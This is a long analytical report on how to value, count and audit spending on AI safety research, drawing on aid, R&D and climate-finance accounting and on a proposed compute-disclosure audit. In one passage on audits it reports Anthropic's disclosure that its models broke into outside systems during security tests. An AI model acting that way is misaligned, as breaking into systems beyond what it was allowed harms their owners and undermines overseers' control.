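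According to its June 2026 announcement, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, the British government set up the two laboratories to make AI cheaper to run, more dependable and easier to adopt. It did not set them up as safety programmes. SOFAIR, led by University College London, will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, will work on systems that learn more efficiently and adapt to new situations.

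Safety has some place in BOLD's plans. Imperial College London's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* describes a goal of building systems that "operate safely and effectively in the real world", and University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* includes AI safety among the university's strengths that the award recognises. But most AI developers want their systems to work safely, and that alone doesn't make their research safety research. BOLD's Nvidia-funded projects could still qualify, but an analyst would need a list of them to decide.

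If the two laboratories and Imperial receive 40 percent of the compute and use a quarter of it for safety research, and the wider community uses all of its 60 percent for safety, then 70 percent of the compute (60 + 10) is eligible. That is $35 million of the $50 million a year, before any adjustment for price or unused capacity. The only information available about the actual split is that the wider community will receive a majority.

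The laboratories' government funding should not be counted as safety spending just because Nvidia's safety pledge names the laboratories. The funding is up to £60 million over six years, plus computing power worth "tens of millions of pounds". The government stated the cash and the compute separately, as it had in March, when the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* announced what was then a single laboratory with £40 million. An analyst can therefore leave out the compute, but "tens of millions" is too vague to include in a total.

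### American rules on gifts other than money

Some charities used wholesale market prices to value donated drugs that the donors had forbidden them to sell in the United States, according to *Answering FAQs around ASU 2020-07 and contributed nonfinancial assets*, a guide from the accounting firm Wipfli. There was also concern that charities were inflating these values to look larger and more efficient. Computing credits that a laboratory can't resell present the same difficulty, because their list price comes from a market in which the laboratory can't sell them.

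In 2020 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting standards, issued rules requiring non-profits to show gifts of nonfinancial assets on a separate line from cash, according to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on Not-for-Profit Entities’ Presentation* (2020). The definition Deloitte quotes includes the use of facilities, intangible assets and services, so it seems broad enough to cover donated compute. A non-profit must also disclose the market it used to value a gift if the donor bars it from selling or using the gift in that market, as Journal of Accountancy's *FASB alters not-for-profit accounting rules for gifts in kind* reports.

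BDO's *FASB Clarifies Presentation and Disclosures by Not For Profit Entities* notes that the term also covers unconditional promises of nonfinancial assets. A non-profit's accounts could therefore include a multi-year compute pledge before its researchers have used any of it. FASB did not change how such gifts are measured, so the rules make an inflated value easier to notice but don't require a lower one. They apply only to recipients that follow American accounting standards, which British universities generally do not.

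The American government's grant rules limit the value recipients can assign to donations. Some federal grants require the recipient to cover part of a project's cost, known as cost sharing, and donated goods and services can count toward that share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the contribution must be necessary, reasonable and supported by the recipient's records, and the recipient can't also count it toward another federal award. The current rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, cap donated equipment at its fair market value at the time of the gift and loaned equipment at its fair rental value. Time on a company's chips is most like loaned equipment, so the equivalent cap would be the market rent.

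The recipient also can't charge the government for something it received free. A rule that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reproduces allows recipients to count donated services and property toward cost sharing, but not to charge them to the grant. If the laboratory in the example had a federal grant, it could count the $21 million of compute toward its own share of the project but couldn't bill the government for it.

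### Credits, used chips, staff time and models

Cloud credits, such as those Amazon offered through the Alignment Project, often expire. A laboratory that receives $1 million in credits and uses $600,000 before the deadline has received at most $600,000 of compute. If it could have bought the same compute for 40 percent less, the gift was worth $360,000. Even that may be too high, because a laboratory with credits left in the final month may run experiments it would not have paid for.

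When a company gives chips away outright, their valuation should reflect their age. *Can I use donated goods or services*, a page of American government guidance, limits the value of donated equipment to the market price of equipment of the same age and condition. Suppose a company gives a university 100 chips that cost $30,000 each when new and now sell for $9,000 each. The gift is worth $900,000, not $3 million. The university should record that value once, when the chips arrive, and not add a rental value for each year it uses them.

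Under federal rules, the value of staff time lent to a project is the employee's regular pay plus reasonable benefits and indirect costs, according to Georgia Tech's *In Kind Cost Share* (2024). If an engineer costs a company $600,000 a year on that basis and spends 200 of 2,000 working hours helping outside safety researchers, the contribution is $60,000. At a consultant's rate of $1,000 an hour, the company could claim $200,000 for the same help. If the company's figure for its own safety spending already includes the engineer's whole salary, adding the $60,000 would count the same time twice.

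Volunteers' time is worth the going rate for the task they do. In an example from the American guidance, a doctor volunteers as an intake coordinator, and the project can't value that time at a doctor's hourly charge. Likewise, if a senior AI researcher volunteers to label data, an analyst should value the time at a data labeller's pay.

If an AI model is on sale, an analyst can easily value free access to it by multiplying the amount of use by the price that a similar customer pays. But an unreleased model, or a version without its usual safeguards, may have no market price. The company's extra cost for computing and support gives a minimum value, which may be far below the value to researchers. For example, $20,000 of computing could let them find a dangerous flaw that they couldn't have found in any other model.

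Any larger dollar value for that access would be a guess. It is more useful to record which model the company opened to researchers, how many could use it, for how long, and whether they could see its inner workings or only its answers. The company may also gain, because outside researchers who test its model without pay and report the flaws are giving it their time.

### Why leaving these gifts out is also wrong

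Counting only cash would avoid this uncertainty, but it would understate support for safety research and favour funders who give money over those who give in kind. If a foundation gave the laboratory $21 million and the laboratory spent it on 7 million chip-hours, a cash total would include the full amount, but it would include nothing if the cloud company supplied the same chip-hours free.

A laboratory that receives $10 million in cash and uses $21 million of donated compute has $31 million of support. Leaving out the compute would understate the total at $10 million, and valuing it at list price would overstate the total at $60 million. The analyst can report the cash and compute separately and leave the value of special model access blank. Separate figures also matter because donated compute can't replace money for salaries, such as the £2 million of government funding that BOLD and SOFAIR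 each have for hiring at least 10 doctoral students.

The choice of price noticeably changes even a total for the whole field. Nvidia's $50 million a year is about 9 percent of the funder bulletin's $566 million for 2025, while $21 million is about 4 percent.

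## Accounting rules that would make totals comparable

Two careful analysts can get different totals from the same AI safety grants if one counts commitments and the other counts disbursements, or if they value donated compute differently. Statisticians who measure national research, foreign aid and global health research have agreed on common rules for such choices, and many of these rules would also work for AI safety. In climate finance, where the parties have not agreed on rules, totals can differ widely.

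### Counting research where it takes place

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* is the international guide to measuring research and development (R&D). Under its method, statisticians survey the businesses, universities and institutes that do research, asking each how much it spent on its own research in a given year and who paid for it. The national total, called gross domestic expenditure on R&D, is the main figure for comparing countries.

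The manual separates intramural R&D, which an organisation does itself, from extramural R&D, which it pays someone else to do. Only intramural spending goes into the total. When a foundation's $1 million reaches a university group through a regranting fund, only the group has intramural spending to report, so the total is $1 million. This gives the same answer as the netting formula without requiring a list of transfers. An AI company's own safety team would count as intramural. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project would be extramural, and would enter the total only as researchers spent it.

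The method leaves out money that a laboratory has received but not spent, so much of Resolution's $160 million would probably be missing from a figure for 2026. If a cloud company donates chip-hours, the laboratory may have no expense to report. A university group may know that its money came from a regranting fund but not which foundation paid the fund. A national total also excludes research abroad, so a British grant to a Canadian university would appear in Canada's figures.

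Collecting figures from performers also takes more work than collecting them from funders, because there are many more performers. The funder bulletin covers eight funders for 2025, and one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended grants to 89 organisations that year.

Performers' accounts need a common rule on timing as well. On a cash basis, as the OECD manual's glossary explains, an organisation records a transaction when money comes in or goes out. On an accrual basis, it records a cost when it arises. If a laboratory pays $120,000 at the start of December for a year of cloud computing, its expenditure for that calendar year is $120,000 on a cash basis and $10,000 on an accrual basis.

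Government budgets form a separate series, covered in the manual's chapter *Government budget allocations for R&D* (OECD, 2015). Analysts build this series from what governments allocate, while the performer survey measures how much government money researchers used. If a government budgets £100 million for AI safety research, and its institute and grant recipients spend £80 million of it by the end of the year, the budget series records £100 million and the performer series £80 million. Both figures are correct, but adding them would count £80 million twice. AISI's £240 million belongs in a budget series, although some of it pays for work other than research.

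### Rules from foreign aid

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments, sets the rules for aid statistics. The current version, *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System (CRS)* (2026), requires all donor countries to report on the same basis. The committee approved it in May 2026, despite the word "draft" in the title.

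Aid statistics separate commitments from disbursements and limit how far ahead donors can report some commitments. For commitments to multilateral organisations, such as the World Bank, the OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* says that a donor should report each year any money it disbursed that year and had not already reported as a commitment, plus what it expects to disburse the next year. If Nvidia's $250 million were a binding promise of $50 million a year for five years, this rule would put $100 million in the first year, $50 million in each of the next three and nothing in the fifth. The total would still be $250 million, but it would be spread over four years instead of counted all at once.

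Loans need another rule, because the borrower has to pay the money back. Donors used to count a qualifying loan at its full face value. Since the 2018 figures they have counted only its grant equivalent, which is meant to reflect the donor's real financial effort, as Zühr and Garret (2019), in *The OECD’s new way of counting ODA loans*, explain. The calculation starts from the grant element, the fraction of the loan that amounts to a gift:

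grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments ÷ face value of the loan).

Suppose a donor lends a non-profit safety laboratory $10 million without interest, repayable in one sum after ten years. The aid rules discount loans to international non-governmental organisations at 6 percent. At that rate the repayment is worth $10 million ÷ 1.06¹⁰ ≈ $5.6 million today, so the loan counts as a gift of about $4.4 million. At 9 percent, the rate for loans to the governments of the poorest countries, it would count as $5.8 million. Loans are probably rare in AI safety, but the example shows why a standard has to fix the valuation method as well as the category.

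The aid rules also have a test for money that goes through a shared fund. A contribution counts as pooled if it loses its identity in the recipient's finances. If the donor still largely decides who receives the money, for what and on what terms, the contribution counts as the donor's bilateral aid. These rules apply to intergovernmental bodies, but the test would help with the Alignment Project. Canada's C$1 million pays for Canadian research through a Canadian institute, so it looks earmarked, and a tally could list it under Canada.

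When donors pool money in an institution, the OECD credits each donor with a share of what the institution pays out. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* attributes $50.5 billion of the development banks' $71.3 billion of climate finance in 2024 to developed countries, based mainly on what each country contributed to the banks. If OpenAI's £5.6 million were pooled with the rest of the Alignment Project's £27 million, OpenAI's share would be 21 percent, and in a year when the fund paid out £9 million, OpenAI would be credited with £1.9 million. The OECD's *Resources for reporting development finance statistics* (2024) notes that this method requires data on both the money coming in and the money going out. Most of the Alignment Project's backers haven't published their contributions.

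### Matching both sides of a grant

The closest model for AI safety is probably G-FINDER, a yearly survey of spending on new drugs, vaccines and other health tools for poorer countries. Policy Cures Research, a think tank in Sydney, runs the survey with money from the Gates Foundation. It sends the survey to more than 900 organisations in about 60 countries, according to its *Introduction to the G-FINDER project*.

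According to Policy Cures Research's *G-FINDER* page, funders list each grant they paid during the year, and recipients list each grant they received. Software matches the two lists, then staff review individual grants and contact both sides about any discrepancy. A regranting organisation reports both what it received and what it passed on, and Policy Cures Research asks it for an identifier that links the two. The same procedure would show how much of Longview's $60 million for 2025 also appears under other funders in the bulletin.

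The survey counts only money already paid out, not commitments. Some timing differences remain, because a payment made in late December may arrive in the recipient's next financial year, and researchers spend the money later still. Policy Cures Research considers this a minor problem for long-term trends. It would matter more in AI safety, where a large funder's commitments can double in a year.

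Companies have no grants to list, so they report staff numbers, salaries and direct project costs. Policy Cures Research checks these against other companies' costs and asks about any that look unusual. An AI version of this reporting would have to count compute as a direct cost, but actual staff numbers and salaries would be much better than the guesses available for Anthropic.

G-FINDER excludes in-kind gifts because it is hard to value them and to tell what share supports the research being counted. This is reasonable for a total meant to approximate cash spending, but the same rule would leave out too much donated compute in AI safety.

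The survey also has a useful rule for research with a commercial purpose. An advisory committee of 17 experts helped to define "neglected disease", partly by considering whether a commercial market already encourages companies to do the research. The survey excludes pneumonia drugs because their market is large enough, but includes some pneumonia vaccines. A similar rule for dual-purpose AI work would exclude research that a company would do even if it had no concern for safety. It would exclude much human-feedback training and probably include tests for dangerous capabilities. This rule would be harder to apply, because a company's reasons for studying its own model are harder to observe than the market for a drug.

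G-FINDER labels money that fits no category "unspecified", and this label now covers well under 3 percent of funding. It separately reports general support for organisations that work on several diseases. An AI safety survey could also report general-support grants separately instead of guessing how the recipient divides them.

### The dispute over climate finance

In 2009 developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries, and later extended the goal to 2025. According to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), they first exceeded the goal in 2022 and did so again in 2023 and 2024, when the total was $136.7 billion. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the charity Oxfam, estimates the countries' real financial effort in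 2024 at $32.7 billion to $44.7 billion.

| Channel, 2024 | OECD, $bn | Oxfam, $bn | Difference, $bn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Donor governments' own programmes | 43.9 | 18.9–28.0 | 15.9–25.0 |
| Development banks | 50.5 | 9.9–11.3 | 39.2–40.6 |
| Climate funds and other multilateral bodies | 7.2 | 4.0–5.4 | 1.8–3.2 |
| Export credits | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Private finance | 30.6 | 0 | 30.6 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 136.7 | 32.7–44.7 | 92.0–104.0 |

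Over a third of the difference comes from private finance and export credits. The OECD counts private investment that public money helped to attract. Kowalzig and colleagues count it as zero, on the grounds that an investor's money isn't assistance from a government. They also count export credits as zero, because governments expect them to be commercially viable.

Most of the rest comes from loans. The OECD's climate total includes them at face value, while Oxfam's includes only their grant equivalent. Kowalzig and colleagues estimate a grant element of −4.6 percent on ordinary loans from the World Bank's main lending arm in 2024, meaning that the bank can expect a small profit after borrowing costs and the risk of default. Before attribution to developed countries, a $100 million loan on those terms counts as $100 million under the OECD's rule and −$4.6 million under Oxfam's.

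The third rule concerns projects that are only partly about climate. When climate is a secondary aim, Oxfam's estimate usually counts 30 to 50 percent of the cost, while some donors count all of it. This mainly affects the donor governments' own programmes. It explains none of the $40 billion difference for the development banks, because Kowalzig and colleagues accepted the banks' own figures for each project's climate share.

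The two totals also use different records. The OECD's figure for governments' own programmes comes from the climate reports those governments submit to the United Nations. Oxfam's figure comes from the OECD's database of development finance, which covers fewer countries and sometimes records a project under a different year. The differences in the table therefore don't exactly measure the effect of the counting rules.

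The OECD has a good case for its total. The goal was to "mobilise" $100 billion, which suggests that private money should count, and the OECD notes that its framework follows what the parties to the Paris Agreement decided about sources and types of finance. The framework also has rules against overcounting. When several public bodies help attract the same private investment, each may claim only its own share, and private investment that no public body helped attract doesn't count.

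Counting loans at face value is also reasonable, because a country that borrows $100 million can build a $100 million solar plant, even though it has to repay the loan. The OECD's total is closer to how much climate investment the money paid for, while Oxfam's is closer to how much the donors gave up. Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the reported figures are not wrong and do not break the agreed rules, though the title of Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* suggests otherwise.

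When Kowalzig and colleagues valued loans by the OECD's own method for aid, they got $36.6 billion to $49.3 billion, still far below $100 billion, so the disagreement isn't mainly about Oxfam's choice of discount rates. Whether the goal was met therefore depends on a rule that nobody had settled when governments set the goal. The proposal that AI companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use could easily have the same problem.

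Oxfam could produce its estimate because the OECD publishes data on individual projects, including the type of finance and the climate labels. Readers who disagree with the official rules can apply different ones to the same data. Nobody can yet do that with Nvidia's valuation of its compute pledge.

### A minimum record for each grant

A minimum standard for AI safety spending could combine these rules in one record with 12 fields. No funder or standards body has adopted this combination.

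In an invented example, a foundation promises £900,000 over three years for interpretability research at a university. It sends the money through a regranting fund and pays the first £300,000 in 2026. The foundation's record for that year would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Foundation A | Crediting the fund with the foundation's money |
| Recipient | Regranting fund B | Missing a transfer between two bodies in the tally |
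| Performer | University group C | Adding the same research again from the university's accounts |
| Amount | 300,000 | Including the £600,000 still to come |
| Currency | Pounds sterling | Taking a dollar figure for the grant as new money |
| Period | January to December 2026 | Comparing several years of support with one year's budget |
| Stage | Disbursement | Adding pledges to payments |
| Cash or in kind | Cash | Adding computing credits to money |
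| Valuation method | Amount transferred | Mixing list prices with market prices |
| Safety category | Technical research: interpretability | Mixing research with campaigns or training |
| Dual-purpose rule | Mainly safety, counted in full | Comparing totals that treat mixed work differently |
| Source | Payment record, grant no. 26-014 | Repeating an error from a press report |

Suppose the foundation pays the fund £300,000. The fund keeps £15,000 for its costs and passes £285,000 to the university group, which spends £210,000 by the end of December. Under the same grant number, the foundation would record a payment of £300,000, the fund a disbursement of £285,000, and the group an expenditure of £210,000. Adding all three records would give £795,000. An analyst would use only the £210,000 to measure how much research took place, and only the £300,000 to measure how much the foundation paid.

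The dual-purpose field records the rule without changing the amount. An analyst who prefers to count 60 percent of interpretability work can multiply the group's £210,000 by 0.6 to get £126,000. If a company also donated compute to the group, the donation would need a separate record, with the chip-hours and unit price entered under "valuation method".

There is no field for additionality, which belongs in a separate estimate, although the aid rules do require it for some private-sector investments.

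Much of this information already exists, though databases label it differently. To study funding for women's economic empowerment, the aid-transparency group Publish What You Fund had to match the columns of several databases. Its *WEE Data collection methodology* (2021) shows that the funder appeared as "Provider organisation" in one, "Agency name" in another and "Managing Department" in a third. Large foundations can also supply such data. The OECD's *Methodology* describes a survey, run from June 2024 to September 2025, in which they gave the recipient, yearly commitments or disbursements, type of finance and expected duration of each grant. The safety category and the dual-purpose rule would be new.

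### Three lines instead of one sum

Totals built from these records should have separate lines for cash, in-kind contributions and companies' internal work. Cash has a known value, but the value of in-kind contributions depends on the prices chosen, and the figure for internal work depends on how a company classifies its own projects. Internal work may be the largest of the three, so in a combined total, a small change in how it is defined can hide a large change in the other two. The table shows invented figures at the expenditure stage, in millions of dollars.

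| Line | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash for outside research | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| In-kind contributions | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Companies' internal work | 900 | 1,100 | +22% |
| One sum | 1,400 | 1,480 | +6% |

Total reported spending grew modestly, although support for researchers outside the companies fell by 24 percent. If the companies' $200 million increase came from relabelling human-feedback training as safety research, total spending under the first year's definition fell from $1,400 million to $1,280 million.

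The lines must not overlap. When a company gives cash to a university, it should report the money in the cash line, not under internal work. When it lends an engineer to an outside laboratory, it should subtract that time from its internal figure and report it as an in-kind contribution.

### Objections

Reporting takes time, and small groups have little to spare. If one record takes 20 minutes, which is a guess, a group with five grants would need less than two hours a year. Manifund counted 189 grants from Coefficient's AI fund in 2025, which would take 63 hours to report. Tracking how staff divide their time would take much longer. G-FINDER lets respondents reuse last year's entries for continuing grants, takes data from public databases for some very large funders, and accepts less detailed entries from respondents who can't provide more. An AI safety standard could go further by requiring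 only yearly expenditure from small groups and collecting the rest from their funders.

Delay may be a worse problem than cost. Careful totals take years to produce. The OECD doesn't expect data on 2025 climate finance before 2027, and under the standard United Nations schedule some figures arrive three or four years late. AI safety is growing so fast that a total published after three years would be nearly useless to a grantmaker. One solution is to publish commitments within a few months, clearly labelled as commitments, and add expenditure when performers close their accounts.

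Secrecy is harder to overcome. G-FINDER protects drug companies by publishing their spending only as combined totals for large multinationals and for smaller firms. This works less well for frontier AI because there are few companies. If three companies together spent $1.2 billion on safety and one of them spent $500 million, that company would know its two rivals spent $700 million between them. With only two companies in the group, each could work out the other's figure. Companies might accept this for a yearly total but not for a breakdown by type of research. For sensitive grants, a funder could publish the amount and withhold the recipient's name. The grant would still count toward the total, but nobody could check it against the recipient's records.

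The most serious objection is that funders will choose whatever categories make them look good. Interim aid rules once counted loans to companies by cash flow and loans to governments by grant equivalent. Samantha Attridge, a researcher at the Overseas Development Institute, warned that this could create "perverse incentives" to support the private sector, as reported in Devex's *OECD DAC members unable to reach a consensus on private sector instruments*. The OECD committee has since moved private-sector investments to grant equivalents as well. Kowalzig and colleagues similarly complain that counting climate finance loans at face value rewards governments for lending instead of giving. In AI safety, counting credits at list price would reward companies for giving credits instead of cash.

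Reporting cash and credits on separate lines removes much of that reward, because a company can no longer raise its cash figure by giving credits. The company could still describe ordinary product work as safety research. To prevent that, someone other than the funder has to write the list of categories and decide the doubtful cases, as Policy Cures Research does when it checks every grant against its inclusion criteria. Those decisions will sometimes be wrong, but a company gains less by describing its own work generously if the same people apply the same criteria to every company.

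## How a spending claim can be audited

A grant record can have all 12 fields filled in and still be wrong, so someone independent has to compare it with other evidence. An auditor of AI safety spending can check whether the funder or company spent the money, whether the money paid for the work claimed, and whether the figures omit anything.

Auditing a spending claim takes several checks, each of which needs different evidence. Suppose a company claims to have spent $50 million on safety research, or 10 percent of a $500 million research budget. Payroll records and invoices can confirm that the company spent the $50 million. To confirm that the money paid for safety research, the auditor has to read project plans and code and talk to the staff. Neither check would reveal that the company's budget figure omitted $200 million that a subsidiary spent on capability research. Including that spending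 would leave the $50 million figure unchanged but lower safety's share of the budget from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

A company can unintentionally leave relevant records out of a review. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, all those in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company found the set a month later while gathering material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An audit of spending can fail in the same way if the auditor looks only at the projects or accounts that the company thought relevant.

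### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is an independent checker's stated degree of confidence that a reported figure is right. Auditing standards distinguish two levels. For limited assurance, the auditor mainly questions staff and checks whether the figures fit together, for example whether safety pay rose roughly in line with the number of safety researchers. The auditor then reports finding no sign that the figure is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor also inspects a sample of the underlying records and tests the company's controls, then states that the figure is right in all material respects. The yearly accounts of listed companies need reasonable assurance, which is still not a guarantee because auditors work from samples and managers can hide things from them.

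An error is material if it could change a reader's decision, so the threshold for material errors has to depend on the figure being audited. If a company spends $10 billion on research, including $600 million on safety, an auditor who tolerates errors of up to 5 percent of the research budget could pass a safety figure that is wrong by $500 million. A threshold of 5 percent of the safety figure would be $30 million.

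Limited assurance would be a large improvement on most current totals. Reasonable assurance costs more and makes most sense where something depends on the figure, such as compliance with a legal minimum.

### Checking grants

An auditor of grants can begin by matching the funder's records with the recipients', as G-FINDER does, and should do this in both directions. The auditor can look for each payment on the funder's list in the recipients' accounts to find grants that never arrived, then check the recipients' accounts against the list to find grants that the funder left out. Only the second check could find the grants that Coefficient Giving doesn't publish.

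The auditor next tests the payments. Suppose a foundation reports 200 safety payments worth $100 million. The ten largest add up to $70 million, so the auditor checks each one against bank records and grant agreements, and finds no mistakes. From the other 190, worth $30 million, the auditor draws 40 at random. These are worth $6 million, of which $300,000 paid for work unrelated to safety. That is 5 percent, so the best estimate of the error across all 190 payments is $1.5 million, which leaves $98.5 million of safety spending. A different sample of 40 might have given a different estimate, so the auditor should also report a margin of error.

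Bank records don't show how a recipient used a grant. If the grant is for a particular project, the auditor can compare the project's budget with timesheets, payroll and invoices for computing. If the grant is for general support and 70 percent of the recipient's whole budget goes to safety research, the auditor can reasonably count 70 percent of the grant as safety spending.

Papers, code and datasets are also worth inspecting, though they are weak evidence of how much a group spent. If a paper thanks three funders, an auditor who looks at each grant separately could accept it three times as proof of a full project. A missing paper doesn't prove that the money was misused, because honest research often fails. Auditors can learn more by checking whether the output fits the grant's stated purpose and whether its authors were on the project's payroll when they did the work.

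Fully auditing every grant would be wasteful. A $20,000 audit of a $100,000 grant, for example, would cost a fifth as much as the grant itself. Many recipients already have their accounts audited each year, so a funder could rely on those audits to check whether the money arrived and pay for closer checks on a random sample of grants.

### What public auditors can already examine

Much of this already happens when the money is public. Britain's National Audit Office audits the accounts of government departments and gives an opinion on whether they used the money for the purposes Parliament approved. It can also study whether a programme gives good value. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office and the agencies' inspectors general can examine federal programmes. Organisations that spend $1 million or more of federal awards in a year generally need an audit that tests whether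 they kept to the terms of those awards.

A clean opinion on a whole department is still poor evidence about a small part of it. DSIT spent £15.5 billion in 2025–26. If its auditor used the common rule of thumb that errors below 1 percent of spending are immaterial, the threshold would be £155 million. The first allocation gives the AI Security Institute an average of £60 million a year, so the institute's entire budget could be in the wrong category without affecting the opinion. A study of the institute alone would be much more informative about its spending.

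Public auditors oversee public money, so they can examine a government grant to a company but have no general right to find out how an AI company divides its own research budget.

### Dean and Larsen's plan for company compute

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a four-step method for auditing that division, at least for compute. They want AI companies to be able to prove that they have slowed down capability research, so a figure for safety research is partly a by-product.

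1. Log every job. Besides the chip-hours, owner, code and datasets of a research job, the company records the type of chip, the time, and links to the jobs and AI agents that the job started. For a job that runs a finished model, the log adds the model and the amount of text processed. It usually includes the conversation too, unless the customer's terms forbid the company to keep it.

2. Classify the jobs and add them up. AI systems and people decide which jobs advance capabilities. The company converts different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and estimates how much of its compute was idle.

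3. Publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and give an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.

4. Have a third-party auditor verify the disclosure.

In the proposal's hypothetical disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for non-capability research and 19 percent for serving customers. Another 2 percent also serves customers, but the company later uses the results for training, so it counts toward capabilities and brings that total to 66 percent. Dean and Larsen's blog version includes a second hypothetical disclosure, in which the company has slowed down. Its capability compute falls from 66 to 20 percent, and its non-capability research rises from 4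 to 11 percent.

If a company's safety team uses older chips, overrating those chips in the conversion between chip types raises the safety share without any more safety work. Under the proposal, companies would publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders could redo the calculation.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the two parts of the plan's verification. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed split, and that no other compute is in use. The log helps with the first part, but for the second they need records from outside it, such as chip purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity bills. The narrow supply chain helps, since one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025).

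Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is strong enough to stop a company determined to evade it. Such a company could use outside compute or classify capability work as something else, so Dean and Larsen want disclosures to state that the company does neither. Executives could also lie in a disclosure, or employees could deceive them. But under the proposal, a chief executive who faces penalties for a false figure has a good reason to check it internally first.

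To verify a dollar amount, an auditor would also need chip prices and payroll records, which the log doesn't contain.

### An error of 6 percent

Dean and Larsen argue that additional safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to cheat. They don't state in their summary what the 6 percent is a percentage of, so the table applies three readings to their invented split.

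| Meaning of "6 percent" | Capability research (64% disclosed) | Non-capability research (4% disclosed) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 percentage points of all compute | 58–70% | 0–10% |
| 6% of capability compute, in the wrong category | 60.2–67.8% | 0.2–7.8% |
| 6% of each disclosed figure | 60.2–67.8% | 3.8–4.2% |

Points of total compute would be a natural unit for the error, because Dean and Larsen want to cap capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute. If that is the unit, the method works well for its main purpose, since a company that discloses 20 percent for capabilities is using at most 26 percent, far below the original 66. For safety, though, the error is larger than the 4 percent being measured, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent. Even after the hypothetical slowdown, the 11 percent for safety could be anywhere from 5 to 17.

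Anthropic's separate figure of about 6 percent for safety is a share of research compute in one week. If research took up 68 percent of all the company's compute, as in the invented split, safety would take up about 4 percent of the total, which is also less than a six-point error.

The cause of the error matters as much as its size. If the company hides 6 units of capability compute outside the log for every 100 inside it, the non-capability share falls only from 4 percent to 3.8 percent (4/106). If the error comes from mislabelled jobs instead, all of the 4 percent could be capability work.

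Even when nobody cheats, mislabelling distorts the safety figure because capability research is so much larger than safety research. Suppose reviewers classify 97 percent of compute correctly in both categories. Out of every 100 units of compute, they correctly count 3.88 of the 4 non-capability units as non-capability, but they also add 1.92 of the 64 capability units. The reported safety figure is then 5.8 percent instead of 4, an overstatement of 45 percent. The capability figure is 62.2 percent instead of 64, a difference that would hardly matter when checking a slowdown.

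### What a sample of 30 projects can show

An auditor can get a much better estimate by sampling the safety category directly. Dean and Larsen's 30 projects are a start. If a fraction *p* of the compute in the category is mislabelled, the chance that 30 random draws miss it altogether is

(1 − *p*)³⁰.

If 10 percent of a category is mislabelled, a random sample of 30 projects has about a 4 percent chance of containing no mislabelled ones. If 5 percent is mislabelled, the chance is 21 percent. An auditor who reviews 30 projects and finds nothing wrong can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 9.5 percent of the category is mislabelled. For a disclosed share of 4 percent, that is an error of under 0.4 percentage points, a small fraction of six percentage points.

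The estimate is less certain when the sample contains mislabelled projects. If 3 of the 30 projects turn out to be capability research, the best estimate is that 10 percent of the category is mislabelled, but at the same level of confidence it could be as much as 24 percent. The real safety share would then be about 3.6 percent, and possibly as low as 3.0 percent. Larger samples reduce this uncertainty but take more work. To rule out mislabelling above 1 percent, an auditor would have to check 299 projects and find none mislabelled.

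These figures assume that the auditor can recognise capability research from a written description. The company writes the descriptions, so the auditor should also look at the code. The sample only shows whether the safety category contains work that doesn't belong there. To find safety research that the company filed under capabilities, the auditor needs another sample, drawn from the 64 percent. Neither sample can reveal compute that was never logged.

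### Who could require an audit

Anthropic made the most direct promise in its September 2026 post on measuring AI development. It said that it would embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to "monitor key metrics such as the ones in this piece", which include the division of compute, but spending in dollars is not mentioned. Monitoring a metric is also a looser task than giving a formal opinion on it, and Anthropic made the promise voluntarily.

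California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it penalises materially false statements about whether they follow it. The framework must cover the use of outside assessors, but it need not cover safety spending or compute shares. A company could voluntarily add a compute disclosure, which Dean and Larsen recommend as a first step.

The text of Illinois' SB 315 still needs to be checked to see whether auditors must examine spending or the division of compute. A general requirement to audit safety practices would not produce a spending figure for a company that doesn't publish one.

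The White House accord of September 2026 provides for internal controls and an external auditor at the companies that signed it. Those auditors might be well placed to check what share of its compute a company spends on safety research. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that declined would face no legal penalty.

Securities law has the strongest sanctions, and Dean and Larsen would like it to eventually cover the disclosure. If Anthropic added a safety share to its filings, a materially false figure could expose it to lawsuits and regulatory action. But the auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements, so the company would have to pay for separate assurance on a share reported elsewhere in the filing. It might also argue that an error is legally immaterial because investors don't care whether the share is 4 or 6 percent, even if the difference matters a great deal to others.

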